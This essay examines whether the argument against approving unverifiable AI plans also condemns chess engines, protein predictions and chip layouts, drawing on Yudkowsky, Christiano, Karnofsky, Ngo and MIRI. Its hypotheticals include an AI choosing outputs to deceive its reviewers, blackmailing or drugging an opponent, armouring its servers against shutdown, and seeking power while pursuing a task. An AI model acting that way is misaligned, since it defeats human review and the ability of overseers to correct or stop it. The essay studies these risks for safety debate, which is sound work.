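# Does the argument against unverifiable AI plans also condemn chess engines, protein predictions and chip layouts?

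## The argument about unverifiable plans and the charge that it proves too much

An AI system that outperforms people at a task will sometimes produce outputs that people cannot evaluate by thinking them through. Researchers in AI safety worry most about plans with large consequences, such as plans for a new technology or for running an economy, when the main safeguard is a person who reads and approves the plan before anyone carries it out. The unverifiable-plan argument is an attack on that safeguard. Its central claim is that approving a plan whose consequences you cannot foresee amounts to trusting whatever produced it.

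One objection to the argument against unverifiable AI plans is that it proves too much. Chess players study engine moves that no grandmaster would have found, biologists plan experiments around protein shapes that a neural network predicted, and engineers manufacture chips that software laid out. None of them can confirm the output by reading it, yet it would be odd to call them reckless. If the argument implies that they are, something is wrong with it. Whether it does depends on its exact claim.

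### The argument in four steps

The best-known statement is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2022. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and the list gives his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to end in catastrophe. Points 28 to 30 concern human checking. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

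1. People cannot foresee by inspection what following the output will bring about. (Inspection here means reading an output and working out its effects for yourself.)
2. Whoever approves it anyway relies on the producer, the system that made the output, having chosen well.
3. So approval amounts to trusting the producer.
4. If that trust was not already justified, approval adds no safety.

Most of what Yudkowsky writes in those three points supports the first step. In point 28 he argues that a system better than people in some domain considers options they would never think of, so they "cannot mentally check all the possibilities it examines". In point 29 he argues that a plan passes through a vast and partly unknown environment before it has its real effects, so people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". In point 30 he ties the difficulty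 of checking a plan to its value. If people could not have made the plan themselves, that is because it relies on something they did not know, at the very least that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want. The same ignorance stops them from tracing the plan's other results.

MIRI's list later illustrates this with an air conditioner. People of the thirteenth century who were shown a correct design for one would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design exploits physical regularities they had never heard of. They could confirm that a working unit cools by feeling the air, but that would not tell them what the refrigerant does once it leaks. Twentieth-century chemists got this wrong too. They introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930, and nobody worked out that these destroy ozone until the 1970s.

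Yudkowsky's conclusion is limited to a "pivotal act", his term for a deed large enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His stand-in example, which he says he does not advocate, is burning all the world's graphics processors. He holds that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and that could save the world safely, but only after people have checked it. A chess move is not a pivotal act, so the conclusion does not cover it. But his reasons are more general than his conclusion. The objection is that they apply to chess engines too, since nobody can mentally check all the possibilities an engine examines.

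The fourth step is the easiest to overstate, because the claim that inspection "adds no safety" is strictly true only when inspection catches no bad plans. Suppose a plan has probability b of being bad, and a reviewer has probability c of spotting a bad plan and never rejects a good one. The probability that an approved plan is bad is then b(1 − c)/(1 − bc). If one plan in ten is bad and the reviewer catches half of the bad ones, the probability for approved plans falls from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent. If the reviewer catches none, it stays at 10 per cent. A reviewer who cannot foresee everything can usually still notice an obviously harmful first step, such as poisoning a reservoir.

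An adversarial producer, which selects outputs to harm or mislead the people who use them, could push c towards zero. The bad plans that reach the reviewer will then be the ones that look good. Yudkowsky has this case in mind when he says that if a human no smarter than you were trying to fool you, you could not be sure of understanding every effect of their plan. Fooling a reviewer on purpose also requires what he calls strategic awareness, roughly an understanding of who is judging and how they will react, which a chess engine lacks.

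### Inspection, tests and track records

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, disputes the first step. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), published within weeks of Yudkowsky's list, he called the claim that humans could not verify such outputs "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argued from experience in research and development that in virtually every field it is much easier to verify a solution than to come up with one.

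That is a fair description of research and development, but much of the verification there is done by testing rather than reading. Engineers build a prototype and load it until it breaks, and chemists synthesize the compound. Inspection differs from two other ways of checking, as a newly cut key shows. Judging from the key's teeth whether it will open your door is inspection, which most people do badly. Trying the key in the lock is an independent test, a check made before you rely on the output, by a method that does not depend on the producer. The test would be worth less if the locksmith had also supplied the lock. Recalling that the last forty keys from this locksmith all worked is using a track record, the observed results of the producer's earlier outputs. A track record is evidence about the locksmith more than about this particular key.

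Once inspection and testing are distinguished, part of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano seems to be over what counts as checking. Points 28 to 30 give reasons why inspection fails. Point 30 draws the wider conclusion that the output is not "checkable", but nothing in the three points rules out a test. Yudkowsky gives a reason to discount tests much earlier in MIRI's list, where he argues that people must get a dangerously capable system right on the "first critical try". You can take a key that fails back to the shop, but nobody would be left to learn from a failed test of a plan that can kill everyone. Christiano agrees about the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky wrongly conflates it with the claim that nobody can learn much from experiments and failures beforehand, which Christiano denies. This disagreement is substantive, and better definitions will not resolve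 it.

### What it means to prove too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning, applied to another case, leads to a conclusion known to be false. *Proving Too Much* (2013), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of someone who says you can't be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. It is also impossible to disprove the existence of Bigfoot, but nobody thinks you have to keep an open mind about Bigfoot for that reason.

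Philosophers have studied this kind of objection under more than one name. Juthe's *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008) treats it as a general method of refuting an argument by producing a parallel one whose flaw is obvious. Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, argues that the charge can mean at least three different things, and urges anyone who makes it to decide which they mean. That advice is sound, because a parallel case can discredit either the step from premises to conclusion or one of the premises, and each problem needs a different repair.

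Alexander likes the tactic because it can defeat a complicated argument in seconds, without anyone having to take it apart. His readers pointed out its limits in the comments on Slate Star Codex. A successful charge shows that an argument has a flaw, but not where the flaw is. It also does not show that the conclusion is false, since there may be a better argument for it. And the charge works only if the two cases are alike in the right way, which is often what is in dispute.

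A defender can answer in three ways. The first is to show that the second case does not fit the premises. Perhaps people can disprove Bigfoot by searching the forests and testing the alleged hair samples. If that is good enough, the premise that it cannot be disproved was never true of Bigfoot, and the argument about God is unaffected. The second is to admit that the premises hold in both cases but point to a difference that matters. A large ape would leave traces and a god might not, so the lack of traces counts only against the ape. This answer adds a premise about traces to the original argument, and that premise needs its own defence. The third is to accept the conclusion in the second case too, and say that, strictly speaking, nobody should rule out Bigfoot. People call this biting the bullet, and it is harder to do the more absurd the conclusion is.

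### Three producers that people already rely on

Critics of arguments about dangerous AI have used this method before, for instance by taking an argument about a system asked to cure cancer and changing the task to winning at chess. The parallel cases here are three kinds of program.

A chess engine takes a position, searches many possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to, and outputs a move. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and engines that run on a phone now play far better than any human.

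A protein structure predictor takes a protein's amino acid sequence and estimates the shape the protein folds into, which largely determines what the protein does. The best known predictor is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. A biologist cannot tell from the sequence and the predicted shape alone whether the prediction is right.

A chip placement program decides where to put a chip's components, such as its blocks of memory, on the silicon. It searches for layouts that keep the wiring short and uncongested, and the result can look untidy to an experienced engineer. In 2021, Google researchers described a program they had trained by reinforcement learning, which here means trial and error with a score for each finished layout.

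### "This is trust" and "so do not act on it"

The four steps end with a claim about what approval amounts to and a conditional claim about what it adds. In conversation, people often take the argument further and advise against acting on the output at all. The charge of proving too much does not affect these separate conclusions equally.

The modest conclusion is that if you follow an output you cannot check by inspection, you are trusting its producer. This is true of a chess player whose engine recommends giving up a rook for no visible reason. If she plays the move, she is trusting the engine, and most players would say so. The fourth step also holds. If she had downloaded an unknown program that was merely labelled a chess engine, she could have learned very little about whether to play the move by staring at it. The charge succeeds only if the parallel conclusion about chess engines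 is false, and here it is true.

Yudkowsky had described the chess case this way years before he wrote the list. In *Vingean reflection* (2016), he writes that Deep Blue's programmers chose to run it without knowing which moves it would make against Kasparov. But they knew before the first move how it searched the tree of possible games, which gave them a "well-justified but abstract belief" that its moves would aim at winning. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the same holds for anyone who approves the design of another agent, because they must do so before knowing its exact outputs. So he cannot have thought that relying on unforeseen outputs is a mistake in itself.

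The strong conclusion, "do not act", is less defensible, and here the objection works. Telling a player who wants to win and has a good engine to reject a move because its consequences cannot be foreseen is bad advice. If the four steps were enough to rule out acting on a superhuman plan, they would also be enough to rule out the rook move, and they are not. The objection also shows roughly where the gap is. The fourth step is conditional, so reaching "do not act" requires adding that trust in this particular producer is not justified, and that the possible loss is too great to accept without that trust.

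Yudkowsky adds both elsewhere in MIRI's list. He argues that nobody knows how to verify what a trained system is aiming at, that a strategically aware one could behave well to deceive, and that there would be no second chance after the first serious failure. He asks only for "justifiable cause to believe" that a powerful AGI will not kill everyone, rather than the proof or certainty his critics sometimes suppose he wants. He writes that he would accept one with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. The objection therefore does little to weaken the list as a whole, but it is quite effective against the short version of the argument, which goes straight from "you can't check it" to "so don't use it".

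Higher stakes alone do not justify treating superhuman plans differently from chip layouts. After running tests, a company commits a great deal of money to manufacturing a chip whose layout no engineer could vouch for by eye. Someone who wants to keep the strong conclusion for superhuman plans but drop it for chips has to show that the plans have neither comparable tests nor a track record that could substitute for them.

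## The case that the argument condemns chess engines and protein predictions too

The step from "you would be trusting the producer" to "do not act on the plan" requires a further premise, that the producer does not deserve the trust. People who bring up chess engines mostly doubt that premise. Software has recommended things to people for decades without plotting against them, and they ask why a better planner should be different. Holden Karnofsky raised the question fairly loosely in 2012, and by 2022 it had become much harder to answer.

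### A planner that works like Google Maps

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to the organization that later became MIRI. One of his objections was that the organization had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores many routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky wrote that the program has "no reason to try to 'trick' me", since it gains nothing if he takes one road rather than another.

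Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that each follow a pair of instructions. Both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the action's probable intermediate results and the alternatives that also scored well. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, so they could build a very capable planner and leave the execution out. He listed software that people already use this way, including Google Search, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the chess engine Rybka. He concluded that an AGI that works as a tool "ought to be our default picture".

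Driving directions are a poor test of the idea, because a driver can see on the map where the route goes. A commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* noticed this, writing that "you're probably fine" if the directions are for driving, but that someone who follows big and complicated plans without understanding them could "unknowingly take over the world". This is a short version of the unverifiable-plan argument, made ten years before MIRI's list. The chess engine Rybka is a better example for Karnofsky, since chess players do follow moves they don't understand.

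Yudkowsky answered in 2012 that calling a system a tool does not make it much easier to build safely. Karnofsky later became more worried about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, and that the tool-agent distinction was probably one of them. Getting to know the field changed his mind about the experts, but that does not settle whether the distinction is sound.

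### Most of the plans that would work

Karnofsky offered the reassurance that a tool has no motive to deceive. According to a later argument, a tool could be dangerous even without such a motive.

In 2021 Yudkowsky held a long written debate with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong and posts there as Raemon, tried to identify what they disagreed about. He wrote it as a lightly fictionalized conversation with John Wentworth, another safety researcher, who makes most of the argument.

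Nearly all possible plans for curing cancer would fail. Most of those that would work involve gathering resources and power, because these help with almost anything difficult, and most ways of gathering power are bad for people. "Get power" is a simple instruction, while a full account of what humans value is long and complicated, so few plans happen to respect all of it. An oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, would therefore probably give you a plan that cures cancer but also does great harm. This could happen even if the oracle doesn't want anything, because the difficulty is in choosing the plan.

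This argument is about b, the probability that a plan is bad before anyone reviews it. If the argument is right, b is very close to 1 for hard tasks, and careful review helps less than one might hope. The odds that an approved plan is bad are the odds before review multiplied by (1 − c), the share of bad plans that the reviewer misses. One commenter supposed that there are 10^50 bad plans for every good one and that the reviewer misses one bad plan in a million. The reviewer would then approve 10^44 bad plans for every good one. With only 100 bad plans per good one, the same reviewer would approve 10,000 good plans for each bad one. Another commenter replied that reviewers can check again and combine several sources of information. That helps, but a reviewer who misses a bad plan the first time may well miss it again.

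The argument's weak point is its starting odds. A figure like 10^50 matters only if the oracle picks plans roughly at random, and nobody builds planners that way. One commenter objected that if the rarity of good answers made them impossible to find, machine learning in general would be impossible. A simulated robot moving at random will almost never do a backflip, yet researchers have trained one to do it by having people compare pairs of attempts and pick the one that looked more like a backflip. His critic answered that this does not work for every problem. Anyone can check whether an input produces a given output of a cryptographic hash function, but finding such an input is practically impossible. Each of them seems right about some problems, and the argument doesn't show which kind of problem curing cancer is.

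The word "most" also relies on an unstated weighting of the plans. As another commenter pointed out, it has no meaning for an infinite set without one, and the right weighting depends on the form the answer takes. Suppose the oracle can only output a chemical mixture to inject into a patient. A mixture of nanobots that seize power and then do cancer research would technically qualify, but it needs an enormous number of parts that work together. A far more common bad answer would be a mixture that kills both the tumour and the patient, which is the sort of failure that drug trials exist to catch. If the output is instead a program to run on a server, the program needs a good deal of power before it can treat anyone, and acquiring more is a small further step.

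### Nine tasks in place of one

Ngo replied to Arnold in the comments. He asked readers to go through the post and replace "cure cancer" with each of a series of tasks, and he gave his own view of the argument at several points:

| Task | Does the argument work, according to Ngo? |
|---|---|
| Win a chess game against a grandmaster | Clearly not |
| Write a Shakespeare-level poem | Very likely not |
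| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably not |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| Cure cancer | Open |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| Take over the USA | Open |
| Solve the alignment problem | Open |
| Take over the galaxy | Yes, for the sake of argument |

The argument has the same structure in each case. Ngo asked why training a program to cure cancer would produce a dangerous agent when training one to win at chess does not.

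Ngo's list also helps to find the argument's flaw, because it runs from a task where the argument plainly fails to one where he concedes that it works. A critic can ask a defender where on the list the argument starts to work, and why.

Ngo's reasons for starting with chess appear in a summary of his position that he shared with Yudkowsky in September 2021, published with Yudkowsky's comments as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He observed that people had expected chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding to need something much closer to general intelligence than they did. Programs that were useless for nearly everything else mastered them. He expected the same to happen with theorem-proving, programming and many types of scientific research. Protein prediction therefore supports the objection both because biologists use its outputs without being able to check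 them by reading, and because it is a scientific problem that turned out not to need general intelligence.

Ngo thought that humans' need for initiative and long-range planning to cure cancer was weak evidence that machines would need them too. He argued that programs beat us easily at chess because humans are bad at many kinds of abstract thinking, and that a system with much less initiative than a person might beat us at cancer research too. He also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's line between safe and dangerous tasks seemed to fall between most people and Einstein, a narrow gap on any scale that includes both chimpanzees and superhuman machines.

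Another commenter proposed that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably do it. Founding a billion-dollar company is hard and closely tied to the world, so it probably takes a dangerous system. Writing a great poem was a less clear case. A poem is only words, but its greatness depends on its readers, and swaying them might be easier than writing well.

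Ngo agreed with all of this except where the line fell. He asked why the danger shouldn't begin with tasks half as hard, or two or ten times as hard. The commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but he suggested a mechanism. He said a company that makes its money on the stock market could perhaps run on a special-purpose algorithm, but one that sells a real product against established competitors needs a system that can work out how to outwit them. It is then "not a very big step" for that system to realize that it could outwit humans in general. This explanation is better than one based on difficulty, because researchers could look for the ability it describes. It doesn't establish which side of the line cancer research falls on, though, since much of the laboratory work involves no rivals to outwit.

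### Whether chess is safe for the right reason

Some people who replied to Ngo thought he had misread the chess case. One wrote that chess programs behave well because we can fully describe the space they search. Every candidate is a legal move, and checkmate has an exact definition. The argument about plans depends on most successful plans being harmful, and no legal chess move harms anyone. Chess is a closed domain, a setting whose rules determine everything an output can affect. A protein structure predictor is similarly limited because it can only output an estimate of where the atoms are. That estimate is not a plan for gaining power, although it may be wrong and a biologist may use it foolishly.

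If the planner may consider anything in the world, the argument applies to chess too. One commenter imagined asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The oracle tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that the player knows about his affair and lets the player win. Another commenter described an arbitrarily powerful optimizer whose only goal is to win the game. It might amass computing power in case it had made an error, armour its servers so that nobody could switch it off, and drug its opponent.

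Ngo replied that he was asking a different question, "how agentic the first AI that can do task X is". Agentic here means roughly inclined and able to pursue goals in the world. Deep Blue, for example, could beat Kasparov at chess without being a danger to him. Everybody in the debate agrees that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer is dangerous, but it would be dangerous with almost any task, so its behaviour at chess is very little evidence about chess or cancer. If the first AI that can do something really important is not very agentic, people can use it without waiting for the dangerous kind.

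To show why this might happen, Ngo imagined someone watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans took over without having solved it. Their intelligence is general, but better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics. An AI might be the opposite, able to do groundbreaking science but comparatively bad at seizing power. Ngo accepted that this is no longer reassuring once a system is capable enough to take over easily anyway.

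Yudkowsky expects no such gap, because he thinks intelligence and agency are very closely linked. Commenting on the 2021 summary, he said that an AI which only produces plans becomes an agent once someone connects its outputs to a motor, so "it can hardly be much cognitively different from an agent". He and Karnofsky agree that the execution step is easy to remove, but Karnofsky concluded that removing it makes a planner safe, while Yudkowsky concluded that removing it changes very little.

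Ngo's reply deals well with the powerful optimizer but less well with the point about search spaces. Deep Blue was harmless largely because its options were chess moves. If no system can cure cancer without searching options in the wider world, the first one to do it will lack the feature that made Deep Blue safe.

Nate Soares of MIRI gave a reason to think many important tasks are like this. He wrote in the same thread that even at chess, no program can write out all its moves before the game, because there are too many possible replies to cover. A research plan would have to specify in advance how to interpret every possible experimental result. An oracle asked for a full plan will therefore either find none, run out of time or memory, recommend running some other reasoner that reacts to events, or ask for observations as they arrive and return one step at a time. In the last case, you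 get "a local and by-default-inscrutable action" and have to trust the oracle.

That is also a fair description of a chess engine, which people trust with good reason. Soares shows why nobody will be able to read the whole plan beforehand, but not that trusting the oracle one step at a time would be a mistake. He also granted that people might cure cancer without a grand plan, through "a stupid amount of high-speed trial and error", though he knew of no pivotal act that looked as easy.

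### The Riemann hypothesis, four years later

When Ngo wrote the list, chess was the only task on it that a program could do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). McBurnett writes in *After the heroes* (2026) that no human has read it through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

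Inspection fails almost completely here, yet mathematicians who accept the theorem are not being reckless. Ngo's guess about this task was right. No one had solved the problem in more than 160 years, so extreme difficulty for humans does not by itself make an answer unsafe to accept.

Yudkowsky drew the line differently in his 2021 comments to Ngo. He said he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but not with an AI that designs nanomachinery, a problem of a different order. He thought it no coincidence that nanomachinery offers a path to a pivotal act while a proof does not. The proof still alarmed him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him calling the problem the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely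 test, including the work of improving AI. These views are consistent because a proof can be safe to accept even if the ability to produce it warns of dangerous AI.

The evidence is less clear on Ngo's own question, which is about the first AI that can do a task. The breakthroughs in chess and protein folding came from specialized programs, but the Riemann hypothesis was solved with Claude, a general-purpose model trained on a wide range of human material that can take on many kinds of task. This doesn't refute Ngo, who wrote in the 2022 thread that he did not expect an AI capable of groundbreaking science to be narrow by the standards of the time. It is also debatable whether Claude "can do" the task. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and argues that current AI could not have solved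 the problem without him. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The Riemann case also can't show how much of the safety comes from isolation, because the subject is isolated from the world and software can check the proof without any trust in Claude. Most tasks further down the list have neither safeguard. The real test of a plan for a ten-trillion-dollar company, for example, is to carry it out. Curing cancer helps separate the two safeguards, because it is entangled with the world but researchers can test a drug on cells, then animals, then volunteers.

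### What a defender has to supply

Someone who wants to reject superhuman plans but keep the chess engine, the protein predictor and the Riemann proof needs a principled difference between them. The difference must bear on the reason for expecting harm, and they must be able to state it without first deciding which cases are frightening. They could point out that some of the plans that would succeed would also hurt people, which is what the argument about plans depends on. It isn't enough that cancer is harder than chess, because a problem much harder than chess has already been solved without its answer being dangerous.

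People must also be able to use the difference to tell which side a task from the middle of Ngo's list falls on before they build the system or carry out its plan. Ngo complained that Arnold's post never addressed which side curing cancer is on.

A difference of degree would be acceptable. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a later post on Yudkowsky's side of the debate, describes the gap between chess and longer tasks as "quantitative rather than qualitative", and shrinking. Toxicologists also work with differences of degree, but they can measure a dose and estimate how much is lethal. Nobody in the 2022 thread offered a comparable measure of agency or of entanglement with the world. Without one, even if a defender is right that the danger starts somewhere between chess and the galaxy, a doctor with an AI's plan for treating cancer still won't know whether to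 use it.

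## The reply that the argument only concerns systems that reason about the world and its people

One reply to the charge of proving too much is that the argument applies only to systems that model the wider world, including the people who read their outputs, and that chess engines and protein structure predictors don't do this. The reply is less convincing because Yudkowsky himself used both a chess engine and a predicted protein as examples, ten years before MIRI's list.

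### Two answers to take on faith

Karnofsky's tool would finish by reporting its best plan to the user. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objected that this last step hides a hard problem. Suppose Deep Blue outputs that you must move a pawn or lose the game, and you ask why. The true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a numerical score. Or suppose a planning oracle outputs a DNA sequence and the claim that it codes for a protein that cures cancer. Yudkowsky pointed out that people could not even verify for themselves that the amino acid chain would fold as predicted.

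Yudkowsky agreed with his later critics that inspection fails for chess moves and proteins. Chess engines therefore fit the four steps as they stand, and a defender has to add a premise about how an engine differs from a dangerous planner.

The 2012 essay contains the beginnings of this reply, because Yudkowsky did not conclude that people should ignore Deep Blue's pawn moves. He imagined a user who tires of taking answers on faith and requires every plan to be understandable. He thought this requirement would cause other problems, and gave an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that there is no cure and that the patient will die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. An oracle that scores its answers by how accurate the user's beliefs become could produce this result.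 One that scores them by how well things turn out might output a useful falsehood, and one that scores them by the user's happiness might steer the user towards drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any of these failures was certain.

In each case the program has to predict how a person will react to its words and choose them accordingly. Deep Blue does not do this, and it would output the same move if nobody were there to read it. A demand for explanations can turn a program that only models chess into one that also models people, even though explanations seem to make inspection possible again. Deep Blue's inability to explain itself may therefore make it easier to trust.

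Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to describe precisely what people gain when a human reviewer approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress.

### Knowing who will win without knowing how

People can rely on a chess engine without understanding its moves because they know what it selects moves for. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state of mind, in which you are less sure of what a program will do but more sure of the outcome.

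Arbital illustrates the idea with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are twenty and you have no idea, you can give each of them 5 per cent. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using your probabilities. You have the same expectations about the next move from both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue gives up its queen when you thought that very unlikely, you assume it has found an advantage you had missed and become less hopeful of winning, whereas you assume the same move by RandomBlue is a random blunder.

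Your confidence about the result must therefore come from knowing that Deep Blue selects for winning, since your beliefs about individual moves are identical in the two cases. This supports following an engine's advice, but it is less reassuring about planners in general. If you are wrong about what a strong planner selects for, you should expect it to bring about something else just as reliably. Arbital notes that an observer may be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could tell that it carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

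### Domains too rich to survey

In a simple enough game, this uncertainty disappears. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the person can play perfectly too. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes the opposite case, where people cannot survey in advance the strategies a system might use. In the strong version, the system wins by relying on facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognize the winning strategy if they saw it. Chess is in between. Nobody can predict a good engine's moves, but anyone who knows the rules can list the possible ones, and none of them affects anything beyond the board.

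The rules of chess leave out the world and its people, but a real game takes place in a room. Someone who cared only about the recorded result could bribe the opponent with candy or an offer to lose future games, switch pieces while the opponent looked away, pay the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appeared to have cheated. Even tic-tac-toe is simple only if the program can't act outside the game. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that makes its transistors act as a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player.

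Defenders of the reply conclude that almost every real problem belongs to a rich domain, one connected to too many other things for anyone to bound what can happen in it. One careful version of the claim exempts a machine that can only report what is provable in standard set theory, an exemption that covers something close to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Under this version, people should assume at least a one in three chance that they cannot contain the strategies of any superintelligence with more complicated options, though that figure is a judgement and not a measurement.

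The list of ways to cheat also creates a difficulty for the reply. If a chess game in a room is a rich domain, then the simplicity of chess can't be what makes chess engines safe. Deep Blue played Kasparov in a real building with officials and cameras, and it was harmless there because its search covered only legal moves. "It only plays chess" would be much less reassuring about a general planner asked to win at chess than it is about Deep Blue.

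### Outputs chosen to deceive

The reply depends on a premise in point 31 of the 2022 list, directly after the three points about checking. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with strategic awareness can choose what it shows people in order to deceive them about how capable it is, or even about whether it has strategic awareness. He concludes that nobody can learn such facts from an AI's behaviour if the AI might want to hide them. Point 36 contains a related argument about people as a domain. A superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe considered purely as logic. But people understand their own minds poorly, as optical illusions and hypnosis show, so they should expect to lose to methods they wouldn't understand even after seeing them.

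This difference, unlike difficulty alone, bears on the reason for expecting harm. A bad plan from a strategically aware system could have been selected because it gets past the people checking it, whereas nothing selects a chess engine's mistakes for getting past the player.

A narrow system won't deceive people in this way, but its output can still be wrong. Suppose a program designs proteins by searching for sequences that score well with a structure predictor. It can select a sequence that the predictor is wrong about, because an error that raises the score counts as much as a good design. The result then looks right when it isn't, even though the program has no representation of biologists or anyone else. Arbital similarly notes that a program less competent than people can still be hard for them to predict, because it may search where they don't usually look.

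Point 31 also makes the reply hard to apply. A hospital that wants to use an AI's treatment plan needs to know whether the AI is strategically aware. If it isn't, tests of its behaviour may well show that, but they might show the same thing if it is. Evidence that a system is narrow therefore has to come at least partly from how people built it: what data they trained it on, how large they made it and what outputs they let it produce. MIRI's proposals rely on this kind of evidence.

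### The exception for medicine

Yudkowsky's 2023 *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that if he could write any laws he liked, he might allow one exception, for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train them on internet text and would have to stop training before the systems "start talking or planning". He would drop the exception at once if it complicated the ban.

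MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (15 September 2025) works the idea out in more detail. It considers an international centre with no competitors and a mandate to stop at the first sign of danger. MIRI recommends shutting such a centre down, mostly because it doubts that anyone would run it responsibly. But MIRI says it can't honestly call the project impossible. An AI could be weak and narrow enough to be "passively safe", as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is safe because it isn't smart enough to kill anyone.

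MIRI suggests having a weak AI read medical papers and translate the facts in them into a special-purpose language. Researchers would then train a second, more powerful AI on those facts alone. They can't train it on the papers themselves, because papers mention the outside world and contain many indirect clues about the people who wrote them. Ideally, the second AI would know a great deal about medicine and nothing about human psychology, programming or the possibility that someone might switch it off.

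MIRI does not expect this to work indefinitely. It describes medical facts as "shadows cast by a larger world", and expects an AI that keeps getting better at medicine to start making inferences about that larger world. MIRI lists subjects that would make an AI dangerous sooner, including programming, AI research, human psychology, predicting what individuals will do, and the game theory of conflicts. Large language models routinely learn all of these. MIRI treats every subject an AI has to learn, and every further level of skill, as a "safety burden", and says some burdens are heavier than others.

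In the note, MIRI concedes that such a project could "maybe" find cures for cancer and many age-related disorders before the first warning sign appeared. Ngo had complained that nobody would tell him whether curing cancer was safe or dangerous. MIRI's answer implies that this depends on the system. An AI that knew only translated medical facts might find a cure safely, while one that had also learned to predict and persuade people might not. This is a better answer than a ranking of tasks, but it means abandoning the idea that any AI able to cure cancer must be dangerous.

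GPT-3 doesn't fit the reply well, because it was never narrow. OpenAI trained it on a huge amount of text by and about people, which is the material MIRI wants to keep away from a medical AI. MIRI counts GPT-3 as safe because it is weak. A system can therefore fall outside the argument either because it knows too little about people or because it is too weak to do much with what it knows, and people who make the reply usually mention only the first reason.

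### What the draft agreement permits

A treaty needs definite limits, so it is a good place to see where holders of this view would draw the line in practice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published one in November 2025. They work on MIRI's technical governance team, and their draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

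| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing, and the coalition may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, perform 10^22 operations in roughly a week and would need about two years to reach 10^24. The coalition's technical body may make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other work that its director considers safe. The United States and China could each veto an exception. Developers with an exception could exceed the upper limit under supervision. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits but requires a two-thirds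 vote of a fifteen-member council for exceptions.

The draft therefore allows narrow AI and says that the restrictions on research should leave room for it. But the basic rule depends on a model's size rather than its narrowness, so a small chatbot trained on internet text needs no permission, while a very large protein model needs an exception. People could also keep using the general-purpose models that already existed, dozens of which had taken more than 10^24 operations to train.

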